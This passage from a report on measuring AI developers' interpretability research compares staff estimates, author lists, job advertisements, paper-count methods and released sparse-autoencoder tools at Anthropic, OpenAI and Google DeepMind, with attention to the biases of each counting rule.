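| OpenAI | July 2023 | About 20, perhaps 30 by year end | Superalignment team, all subjects | Leike, on AXRP |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30 to 50 | Long-term safety team, all subjects | Team member, under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 2 | New applied interpretability subteam, once it had hired one person | *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for Applied Interpretability* |
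| Anthropic | Early 2025 | "Substantially larger" than Google DeepMind's | Safety team, all subjects | Shah, a competitor |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | 5 | Lindsey's group only | Smith and colleagues, competitors |

The table has no figure for a whole interpretability team, no two figures for the same company that use the same definition, and no figures for 2022 or 2026. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar's (2026) update to their 2024 account, lists interpretability as one of seven research areas but gives no headcount or growth rate. A new total would have been hard to compare with the old one, because in 2024 the team did much of the company's work on its policy for severe risks, and by 2026 that work involved many teams across Google.

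### Staff pages and LinkedIn

Without a statement from the team, an outsider can try to identify its members one at a time, but job titles are little help. MATS's profile page *Dan Mossing* gives his title as "Member of technical staff" at OpenAI, which almost any researcher or engineer there could have. Only his own description shows that he led the company's interpretability team. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) uses the same title for every role on the Google DeepMind team.

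Past careers don't reliably identify people who work on interpretability either. In a recruitment thread, Anthropic researchers wrote that most of their interpretability team had come from other fields, including physics, biology and data visualisation. A search for people with a background in interpretability would miss many of them.

Profiles also go out of date. Mossing's undated MATS page places him at OpenAI, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list him as an Anthropic researcher in May 2026. He had presumably moved by then. Someone who collected names from both sources would count him at both companies.

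### A survey of the whole field

In 2025, a survey posted on the discussion forum LessWrong applied this method to the entire field of AI safety. It listed known organisations doing technical safety research, with the year each began and an estimate of its current FTEs. Each estimate was an intuitive guess based on the organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications.

The list had 70 organisations. The 67 still active in 2025 employed an estimated 604 FTEs. An exponential curve fitted to the yearly totals gives growth of 21 per cent a year in FTEs and 24 per cent a year in organisations. Interpretability was one of the three largest categories, but these figures cover all technical safety research.

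One organisation, Apart Research, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, which gives some idea of how rough the guesses were. A commenter wondered whether one row counted only core staff and the other included volunteers, but the author replied that the duplicate was a mistake and promised to delete a row.

The author put Google DeepMind at 30 FTEs, and a commenter thought its safety team had "40+". Both figures fall within the range of 30 to 50 that the team gave in 2024. The higher one is more plausible because the team was growing quickly at the time. Another commenter was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. The author explained that they included only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and conceded that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. The survey is therefore most likely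 to undercount staff at the largest developers.

One commenter tried to estimate the overall error by comparing the new version with the author's 2022 version. The new version gave higher figures for past years: for 2016, the number of researchers rose from fewer than 50 to more than 100. The commenter reasoned that the author kept finding people missed earlier, and that the true number was probably 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current total, or roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

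A change in method weakens this argument. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew in a straight line to its current size, while the 2025 version assumed that each had always been its current size. That change raises the numbers for past years even if the survey finds nobody new. The survey may still be well short of the true total, but the revisions don't show by how much.

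### Why constant staffing distorts the trend

Under the 2025 method, the total for any past year is:

total in year t = the sum of current staff at every organisation that existed in year t

An organisation's own growth never enters this sum. The total rises only when a new organisation appears. For example, suppose a field has two organisations. The first starts in 2015 and the second in 2023:

| | 2015 | 2022 | 2025 |
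|---|---|---|---|
| First organisation, true staff | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Second organisation, true staff | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| True total | 2 | 20 | 60 |
| Total assuming constant staffing | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The actual number of staff in the field triples between 2022 and 2025, but the method shows growth of only 50 per cent and overstates how many there were in the early years.

The error is large for Google DeepMind. Because the company began in 2010, the method gives it 30 safety researchers in that year, although Shah dates its AGI safety team to 2016. For 2022, the method again gives 30, while the older straight-line method gives about 24, within the range of 16 to 26 calculated from the team's own growth rates. The survey's author acknowledged the problem and suggested that the straight-line method might be more realistic, except for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

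The survey's growth rate of 21 per cent a year is probably too low. In 2022, its author estimated that about 300 FTEs worked on technical safety, and going from 300 to 604 by 2025 requires growth of about 26 per cent a year. However, this comparison exaggerates growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the earlier one left out.

A commenter compared the 21 per cent growth figure with OpenAI's expansion from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and suggested that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If that is right, the number of safety staff rose but their share of the AI workforce fell. The gap between the two growth rates narrows after allowing for the distortion in the 21 per cent figure. The survey can't show a trend for any single developer, because its method treats each organisation's headcount as constant.

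### Author lists

Author lists are public, dated and specific to one piece of work. The May 2026 paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has 20 authors, all of them at Anthropic, so at least 20 people there contributed to an interpretability project in the preceding months. The number of FTEs could be lower than 20, because some of these people belong to other teams and some may have spent only a few days on the paper. It could also be higher, because the paper doesn't list interpretability team members who were busy with other projects.

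Smith and seven colleagues wrote Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, so the company's interpretability team probably had at least eight people then. Comparing eight with Anthropic's 20 does not show that Anthropic had more than twice as many interpretability researchers, because people are generally named on a technical paper for contributing to its experiments, and a strategy statement needs fewer contributors.

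Combining several author lists gives a more complete count. *Circuit Tracing*, the 2025 paper in which Anthropic introduced its method for tracing circuits, has 27 authors, all listed in the references of Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The May 2026 paper has 20 authors, and only five people worked on both: Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey, Adam Pearce and Sam Zimmerman. Together, the two papers have 42 different authors.

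Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what fraction of a second catch has marks. Applied to the two papers, the calculation is:

27 × 20 ÷ 5 = 108 people

This estimate of the size of Anthropic's interpretability team is almost certainly far too high. When used to count fish in a lake, the method assumes that every fish is equally likely to be in either catch and that none enters or leaves the lake in between. Researchers group by project, so two papers on different subjects share few authors even if the team is small. People also join and leave, and the second paper included people from other teams. All of this reduces the overlap between the author lists, which inflates the estimate.

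The other 22 people named on the 2025 paper had not necessarily left. Two of them, Ben Thompson and Nick Turner, reappear in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, as a co-author and the editor of a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program. The 42 names fit the unsourced estimate of 50, but they would fit a team of 30 or 80 about equally well.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, sometimes before those people appear in author lists. The most systematic study is *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It covers the roles open at leading developers in early March 2026. Research roles made up 12 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Sales and related roles were the largest category at both companies, and their share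 rose over a year from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI.

The study has no separate category for interpretability, but its other figures give a rough idea of how many such openings OpenAI could have had. The company's 21 openings for work on its own chips were 3 per cent of its list, so it had about 700 openings in total. Roughly 50 of them were in research, and interpretability could have been only a small part of those.

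Research can make up a smaller share of a company's job openings because the company is advertising more sales jobs, even if it isn't shrinking its research. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that a single advertisement can lead to one hire, ten or none.

An advertisement for an interpretability job may not correspond to a vacancy. The title of Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability* advertisement begins with "Expression of Interest", and Anthropic notes in it that the team has no opening for a manager but is hiring researchers and engineers. Elsewhere in the advertisement, Anthropic calls the team "fast-growing". This is first-hand evidence of growth, but it comes from a company trying to attract applicants and includes no figures.

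A single advertisement can also cover several kinds of work. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* lists five hiring priorities, including interpretability. Someone counting advertisements could treat this as one interpretability job, a fifth of a job, or several jobs, but each choice would be a guess. A job board's copy of an OpenAI advertisement for an interpretability researcher has no date, so it can show that OpenAI wanted to hire for this work at some point, but not in which year.

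Even so, advertisements can show a change in priorities. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah expected more of their Google DeepMind team's effort to go into putting research into practice, mainly by training current models to be better aligned and guarding against misbehaviour from the company's own AI agents. They also planned to extend interpretability to models that don't reason in readable text. The team could well have hired more interpretability researchers in 2026 while giving the subject a smaller share of its effort.

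### When researchers change employers

When a researcher leaves OpenAI's interpretability team for Anthropic's, OpenAI's count falls by one and Anthropic's rises by one, but the number of people in the field stays the same. Mossing appears to have made this move, which is a significant loss for OpenAI because he led the team. If OpenAI then replaced him with someone new to interpretability, that hire would add a person to the field.

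Researchers moving between developers affects the claim that Anthropic's example led competitors to invest. A competitor that builds a team by recruiting Anthropic's researchers is putting more of its own money into interpretability, but the developers' combined staff grows only if Anthropic fills the vacancies. Counting only the competitor's staff would overstate the change for the field.

Researchers and engineers often move between developers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Some of the rest started or joined new companies. An interpretability researcher who went to a startup such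 as Goodfire would no longer be counted in the large developers' combined total, but would still be working in the field.

In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. In 2025, the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Zeki's figures cover all research and advanced engineering, so they can't show whether interpretability researchers left at the same rate. Zeki also relies on public information and may miss people, and it excludes managers, which would leave out some team leaders.

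Its growth rates are more useful for estimating shares. Zeki finds that since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 27 per cent a year at Google DeepMind, 97 per cent at OpenAI and 152 per cent at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's long-term safety team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and 37 per cent in part of 2024, so it probably became a larger share of the company's technical staff in those years. However, this compares two particular years with a longer average, and it does not measure how much of the safety team worked on interpretability.

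A ten-person team at Anthropic would have had to grow by 152 per cent a year to keep its share of technical staff, reaching about 400 people after four years. None of the author lists or estimates suggests an interpretability team close to that size. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore probably grown since 2022 but shrunk as a share of technical staff.

Developers also train people who go on to work elsewhere. Farquhar and Shah write that many of the outside researchers their team at Google DeepMind has advised now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI or the UK's AI Security Institute. Headcounts include these people only under their current employer, although Google DeepMind's researchers spent time helping to train them.

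### OpenAI after Superalignment

OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. At the announcement, OpenAI had pledged the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had just resigned when the team was broken up, and the company moved the remaining members into other research groups.

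Using the team's headcount to estimate OpenAI's safety staff would give about 20 people in 2023 and none by mid-2024. The actual decline was smaller, because some of those people kept working on similar problems elsewhere in the company. Shah wrote in early 2025 that the size of OpenAI's safety team had "varied drastically" and had probably been similar to Google DeepMind's before people began to leave.

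It is unclear how many of those who left had worked on interpretability. Leike, the best-known case, joined Anthropic to work on supervising advanced AI, studying how strong models learn from weaker supervisors, and automating alignment research, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*. His move strengthened Anthropic's safety work but did not add anyone to its interpretability team.

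OpenAI's interpretability team continued after Superalignment ended. Leo Gao reported some of its results in December 2025, and Mossing's profile and the undated advertisement both refer to continuing research. None of these sources gives the team's size, so it could have grown or shrunk substantially.

OpenAI's talks with Goodfire in the summer of 2026 could have produced a much more visible change. If OpenAI had bought the startup, OpenAI's interpretability staff would have grown sharply without adding any researchers to the field.

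## Counting papers

Papers are easier to count than people because most are dated and name their authors. Four projects have systematically counted leading developers' safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) adds Meta and Microsoft and compares the five companies with six American universities. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) tracks papers at three of the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (Lennart Finke, 2026) uses the publications on companies' own websites.

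| | Where it looked | When a company gets credit | Who assigned subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Company websites and arXiv, January 2022 to July 2024 | Its researcher is first author, or its website carries the paper | The researchers, with a language model as a check | 80 safety papers, 19 of them on mechanistic interpretability |
| Strauss and colleagues | OpenAlex, plus Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, January 2020 to March 2025 | In proportion to its share of the authors | A keyword filter, then a language model | 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI |
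| Conference tracker | All papers accepted at the three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | Two rules: its researchers led the paper, or any author works there | A language model reading titles and abstracts | 2,328 safety papers, 657 of them on interpretability |
| Finke | Company blogs and paper indexes, 2016 to 2025 | The item is on the company's list | A language model reading titles | 378 items, with safety's share falling at Anthropic |

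(arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. OpenAlex is an open database of academic publications.)

Only Delaney and colleagues say anything about how interpretability papers divide between developers, and their data stop in July 2024.

### How much of the safety research is interpretability

Delaney and colleagues went through the posts on the three companies' websites by hand and used a program to find arXiv papers with safety-related terms in their titles. They kept papers about making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, and put each one in a single category. Mechanistic interpretability, a category close to the narrow definition of interpretability, came second with 19 papers (24 per cent), behind 31 on better ways of training models with human feedback. Research on making AI honest had its own category, with three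 papers, so a paper on a probe for detecting lies could have been counted there instead.

An error in the code left relevant arXiv papers out of an earlier version of the study, and the correction in September 2024 raised the total from 61 to 80. IAPS, the institute that published the study, still gives 61 on its web page *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. The corrected study credits Anthropic with "12 out of the 17" papers on mechanistic interpretability, although that category now has 19. The 17 is presumably left over from the first version. If the correction simply added two papers, Anthropic produced 12 to 14 of the 19, or 63 to 74 per cent. By this method, it published more on the subject than Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined.

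The conference tracker covers far more papers, from every kind of organisation. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 accepted papers. It classed 2,328 as AI safety and assigned each to one of 17 subjects. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 28 per cent of the safety papers. In 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to make a model fail. The number of safety papers rose from 48 in 2022 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS.

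Most of this growth came from outside the established AI safety organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were connected to an organisation or funder on the project's list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text were. A rise in interpretability papers at conferences is therefore weak evidence that developers were investing more. The project's post doesn't break down the 657 interpretability papers by developer, but someone could do this with the project's public data, which cover both subjects and organisations.

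Strauss and colleagues used eight categories, including "Interpretability and Transparency". They give the breakdown by company only in charts, and the chart of paper counts omits the number for any category with fewer than ten papers. They report that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, so most of the growth was outside interpretability. Finke sorted publications only into safety, capabilities and other, so his count has no interpretability total.

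### Which company gets the credit

Google DeepMind has 42 safety papers in the conference tracker counting only those its researchers led (primary attribution), or 107 counting every paper with at least one Google DeepMind author. By the second count, OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic has 51. The post doesn't give primary totals for these two, but neither can be above 42, because Google DeepMind had the highest primary total of any company.

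Suppose a paper has ten authors. Two work at Google DeepMind, and the other eight, including the first author, work at a university.

| Rule | Credit for Google DeepMind | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation | 1 | Conference tracker |
| Primary attribution | 0 | Conference tracker |
| Share of the authors | 0.2 | Strauss and colleagues |
| First author or company website | 0, or 1 if Google DeepMind's website carries the paper | Delaney and colleagues |

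Outsiders led 65 of Google DeepMind's 107 papers. Its researchers may have spent months on some of those 65 and a few hours on others. Primary attribution leaves out all of this work, while the any-affiliation rule counts each contribution as a whole paper. If Google DeepMind's staff mentored more students, its any-affiliation count would rise, but its primary count might not.

The tracker credits a fellowship programme such as MATS with hosting a paper even if the programme's name appears only in the acknowledgements. A paper that Neel Nanda supervises at MATS can therefore count for MATS and not for Google DeepMind. The tracker also applied a looser rule to non-corporate organisations, so Mila, a research institute in Quebec, got primary credit for some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. MATS (48 papers) and Mila (46) rank above Google DeepMind partly because of these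 choices. The project estimates that it missed about 10 per cent of affiliations.

Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper:

credit for a company = authors from that company ÷ all authors

This rule reduced the five companies' combined total from 383 safety and reliability papers to 255. It is probably the fairest of the four rules for measuring effort, although it gives the same credit to someone who ran every experiment and someone who commented on a draft.

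Researchers counting papers also have to decide which groups belong to each company. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. Delaney and colleagues left out Google Brain before the merger and included its former staff afterwards, so their figures for Google DeepMind could jump in 2023 without anyone doing more research. Strauss and colleagues avoided the jump by combining Google and DeepMind for the whole period. Partly for this reason, their figure for Google DeepMind is large, at 969 papers on generative AI after adjusting for authorship, compared with 369 for Microsoft, 64 each for Meta and OpenAI, and 62 for Anthropic.

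Meta's figure for safety papers is probably too low, because Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website. Finke left Meta out, as did Delaney and colleagues, and the tracker's post gives no number for it, so none of the four counts provides a figure for Meta's interpretability papers.

### Errors in assigning subjects

Delaney and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to label the papers they counted in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, and they published the raw labels. A commenter on LessWrong noticed that the model had labelled two papers as mechanistic interpretability when they were about other things. One of the researchers replied that the team had reviewed the labels by hand and had already moved both papers to other categories. Two misclassified papers would have been a large error in a category of 19.

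Nobody could check 55,794 papers by hand, so the tracker depends much more on its language model. The project's post gives no accuracy rate for the subject labels, but its own totals limit one kind of error. Suppose that the model wrongly classes a fraction f of accepted papers as safety:

false positives = f × accepted papers

In 2019, the model classed only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety. Even if all nine were mistakes, the false-positive rate f was at most 9 ÷ 2,701, or about 0.33 per cent. At that rate, at most 40 of the 11,979 papers from 2026 would be false positives, but the model classed 999 as safety. A fixed false-positive rate therefore can't explain the growth in safety papers. The rate could have risen, though, since many more papers now mention safety in passing. The calculation also doesn't show how many safety papers the model missed.

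The count probably missed some interpretability papers. Before assigning subjects, the model sorted each paper into AI safety or one of three other classes, one of which included explainable AI. A paper that explained a network's decisions by examining its internal activity could have landed in that class and been left out of the 657. The project acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy and publishes the model's reasoning for each safety paper.

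Names can cause the opposite error. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades for AI companies from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists both "Mechanistic interpretability" and "CoT interpretability" among OpenAI's safety subteams and projects. CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. That reasoning is output, but a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts could easily count research on it as interpretability.

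People who sort papers by hand have similar trouble. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a hand-sorted review of research from 2025, lists 33 papers on reverse engineering, 9 on finding out what a model really believes and 11 on detecting lies and deception. The review's editors write that the lie detectors can be "white- or black-box", but a black-box detector uses only a model's outputs. They concede that the section "isn't very conceptually clean".

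Strauss and colleagues filtered papers by keyword before using a language model. A paper had to contain at least one of about two dozen words, such as "safety", "alignment", "risk" or "interpretability", in its title or abstract. This filter misses some of the most relevant research. For example, it would have discarded one of Anthropic's largest interpretability papers, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced circuits in one of the company's commercial models. The paper's abstract is a single sentence about "internal mechanisms" and "circuit tracing methodology", and neither the abstract nor the title contains any of the keywords.

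Strauss and colleagues used a language model to check whether the papers that passed the filter were about safety, which removed roughly two-thirds of them. They name the model as OpenAI's o3-mini in one place and o4-mini in another, which would make the step hard to repeat exactly. Their count also isn't fully independent of the 2024 study. OpenAlex has no Anthropic papers, so they combined their own collection from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites with Delaney and colleagues' collection. Both counts therefore omit any paper that neither collection included.

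### Safety as a share of what companies publish

Finke estimated how much of three AI companies' research was about safety. He collected 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He used a Gemini model to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, rounded every estimate to a yes or a no, and fitted a trend line for each company. The share of safety research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Anthropic's fall surprised him most, and he called it "very robust", although the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

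Finke suggested that the share of safety research might not have changed and that the teams behind products such as Claude Code had simply begun to publish more. One reader of his post pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. That work includes *Activation Oracles*, a December 2025 project in which researchers trained language models to answer questions about their own internal activity, which counts as interpretability under the middle definition. If most of the missing posts were recent, leaving them out could have produced the downward trend by itself. Finke accepted the criticism and said he would need to make a second version.

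Another reader objected that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has nothing to do with Gemini, its main family of language models. Including these papers makes safety a smaller share of its research than it would be in a count of language model papers alone. This affects comparisons between companies, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's trend.

The same reader thought that public data could not answer Finke's question at all. In the reader's view, the answer depends on how much of the research on the most advanced language models is about safety, and companies publish little of that research. Finke had assumed that companies would publish successful results after about six months. The reader replied that companies rarely share work that helps improve their best models, though many still publish commercially useful safety work.

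For example, a hypothetical company's researchers might complete 10 safety papers and 90 capabilities papers in a year, and the company might publish 9 of each. Safety would make up half of its published papers but only a tenth of all the papers it completed. If the company again published 9 safety papers the next year but only 3 capabilities papers, safety's share of its published papers would rise from 50 to 75 per cent without any additional safety research.

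Finke recommended the *AI Safety Index* as a much better version of what he had tried to do, but its July 2026 edition doesn't give a separate grade for technical safety research, let alone interpretability. It has an indicator for technical safety research, but seven reviewers graded that indicator together with three others, including the company's strategy for extreme risks and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a combined grade of D+, Google DeepMind a D and Meta an F.

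### Where developers publish

Developers publish in different places, so the choice of where to search favours some companies over others. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes mainly on its own website, Transformer Circuits. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated feed of the site's new posts, lists 48 items from 2021 to 2025. A conference count includes none of them unless the researchers also submitted them to a conference. The Future of Life Institute links to separate Anthropic pages for alignment research and for the team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

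Google DeepMind's interpretability team publishes conventional papers but has also put important results in forum posts. The commenter who found the two wrong labels estimated that Delaney and colleagues' data had missed about half of the team's work on mechanistic interpretability. The commenter listed three missing papers and two blog posts, plus two papers that would count under a broader definition. One of the researchers explained that most of these had no search term in the title and that the company's website didn't link to them. The researchers chose not to add them because an exception for one company would have been inconsistent.

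Even a consistent rule can favour one company. Delaney and colleagues let each company decide what counted as a paper, so they included Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which the company's website called a paper, but not similar posts from Google DeepMind. Adding all seven missing items would raise the total from 19 to 26 and lower Anthropic's share from 63–74 per cent to 46–54 per cent. That overcorrects, because nobody searched as carefully for missing work from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it shows that a few items can change the result substantially.

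OpenAI's list has 59 blog posts over ten years, and Anthropic's has 86 over five. Finke suspected that OpenAI was more selective about what it posted. If so, counting posts would make OpenAI appear to do less research than a company that did the same amount but published more of it in small pieces.

Searching through citations also misses some work. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its creator began with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read those it was confident were about safety. The creator acknowledges that the database under-represents blog posts and anything not on arXiv. A reader who used to work with the Transformer Circuits group suggested adding the papers on the group's site. Most were already in the database through copies on arXiv, but two were not.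 The reader also thought the monthly updates were worth including and that the web versions of the papers contained many additional results.

### Anthropic's rank and trend under different rules

Anthropic ranks first or last depending on which count one uses.

| Count | What it compares | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Mechanistic interpretability papers, 2022 to mid-2024 | First of three, with at least 12 of 19 |
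| Strauss and colleagues | All generative AI papers, adjusted for authorship, 2020 to March 2025 | Last of five, with 62 |
| Conference tracker | Safety papers with any author from the company, 2019 to 2026 | Last of the three developers it names, with 51 |

These rankings cover different subjects, so they are compatible. Anthropic could easily publish the most interpretability research and the fewest papers overall. But anyone who estimated interpretability research from the number of safety papers at conferences would rank Anthropic behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the only direct comparison puts it well ahead of both.

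Anthropic's trend also depends on what counts as a paper. The items in the Transformer Circuits site's feed can be counted under three rules. The loosest includes every item. A stricter rule leaves out issues of *Circuits Updates*. The strictest also leaves out essays, informal or preliminary notes, progress updates and cross-posts from Anthropic's alignment blog.

| Year | Every item | Without *Circuits Updates* | Full papers only |
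|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2023 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2024 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| 2026, to 6 July | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Between 2023 and 2024, Anthropic's output nearly doubled, stayed the same or fell by two-thirds, depending on the counting rule. The strictest rule, which counts only full papers, is the least believable for 2024. That year's one full paper reported the extraction of millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a project that took far more work than a typical paper. The team also released three preliminary notes on new methods, each of which another group might have developed into a conference paper. The loosest rule overstates the growth, because much of the increase came from the decision to publish short updates most months.

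All three rules show a large increase from 2022 to 2025. The total grew almost fivefold when every item counts, threefold without the updates, and by a factor of about 2.7 for full papers. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's published interpretability research increased, but not of how much it increased. The increase is compatible with Finke's finding that safety's share of Anthropic's posts fell, because the company's other publications could have grown even faster. The 2026 figures cover only about half a year, and the team has continued to publish since then.

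### Long papers and short notes

Every method so far treats items of very different sizes as equal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has 27 authors, all at Anthropic. The October 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* is one short note by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, and the team asks readers to treat the series like remarks at a lab meeting. The April 2024 issue opens with a notice about open jobs. Each of the three would add one to the loosest count in the table above, though the table ends too early to include the October 2026 issue. Dividing credit between authors' employers doesn't fix this, because a paper with 27 Anthropic authors gets a credit of 1, the same as a paper by a single Anthropic researcher.

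Some studies give more weight to papers that are cited often. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a study of safety research worldwide, Google is among the largest producers of articles, but Carnegie Mellon University ranks first when only highly cited articles count. In the data that Strauss and colleagues collected on generative AI, Google DeepMind's papers have an average of 72 citations, Anthropic's have 131 and OpenAI's have 278. A single omission can badly distort these figures. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, while all of OpenAI's other papers together have 17,709. Citations also measure influence rather than investment, and a paper by two people can be more influential than one that took a large team a year.

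Finke suggested weighting each publication by its number of authors, which is closer to a measure of effort. But the largest projects would then count too heavily. Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and *Circuit Tracing* on the same day, each with 27 authors. Together they would have a weight of 54, although at least seven people worked on both. Counting each person once a year would avoid the duplication, but that would mean estimating staff from author lists, with all the gaps of that method.

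## Counting released tools and dictionaries

Besides papers, developers release software, trained dictionaries and whole models for other researchers to use. Preparing these takes work that a count of papers leaves out. Some also take a lot of computing power to make, so they are among the few public signs of spending on computing power.

### What a release can contain

Readers can learn what researchers found from a description of results, but they can't check it on the model. With the code, they can apply the method to another model if they have enough computing power. With a trained dictionary, they don't need the computing power to train one themselves. An interpretable model is a whole network that researchers built to be easier to understand. A hosted demonstration runs in a web browser, so visitors don't need special hardware.

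Every release below came with a description of results, so the table covers only the other four parts. "Trained tools" are mostly dictionaries but include other trained instruments for reading a model's internal activity.

| Date | Developer | Release | Code | Trained tools | Interpretable model | Hosted demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Features of Claude 3 Sonnet | No | No | No | Browsable examples |
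| June 2024 | OpenAI | Features of GPT-4 and GPT-2 small | Yes | GPT-2 small only | No | Viewer for both |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope | Tutorial | Yes, for Gemma 2 | No | Yes |
| March to May 2025 | Anthropic | Circuit tracing | Yes, in May | Google DeepMind's, for Gemma 2 | No | Yes, in May |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Weight-sparse transformers | Yes | Circuits found in the models | Yes | Yes, from 2026 |
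| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2 | Yes | Yes, for Gemma 3 | No | Yes |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Natural language autoencoders | Yes | Yes, for open models | No | Yes |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Jacobian lens | Yes | Yes, for open models | No | Yes |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | J++ lens | Yes | Yes, for open models | No | Yes |

Anthropic has the most releases, with five of the nine rows, and the other two developers have two each. But Anthropic ranks last on dictionaries for a company's own models, because it has released none for any Claude model. Both of Google DeepMind's releases cover what were then its current open models.

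Most of the demonstrations run on Neuronpedia, a platform from Decode Research, so people outside the developers did much of the work on them.

### The dictionaries of 2024

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described three dictionaries that Anthropic used to study the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many features in the larger two were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Two weeks later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4 with far fewer dead features.

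| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Working features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, smallest | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Anthropic, middle | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Anthropic, largest | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| OpenAI, largest | 16 million | 7% | 14.9 million |

Anthropic's largest dictionary had twice as many features as OpenAI's, but fewer working ones. Training cost rises with the total number of features, including dead ones, so the total is better than the number of working features for estimating what a company spent. The number of working features is more useful for judging what its researchers gained from that spending.

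Even a working feature may not match anything real in the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data with known true features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, despite accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

OpenAI's researchers also changed how a dictionary limits the number of active features. In place of the usual penalty λ‖z‖₁, they kept the k largest entries in the list z and set the rest to zero:

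z = TopK(W(x − b))

Training then had to minimise only the main rebuilding error, ‖x − x̂‖², plus a small extra term to train dead features. The autoencoder learns W and b, while the researchers choose k directly. When they replaced GPT-4's activity with the rebuilt version, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

OpenAI released much less than it described. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), outsiders could browse GPT-4's features in a viewer, but the dictionaries they could download were for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2023) lists an earlier OpenAI dictionary for the same model, from December 2023.

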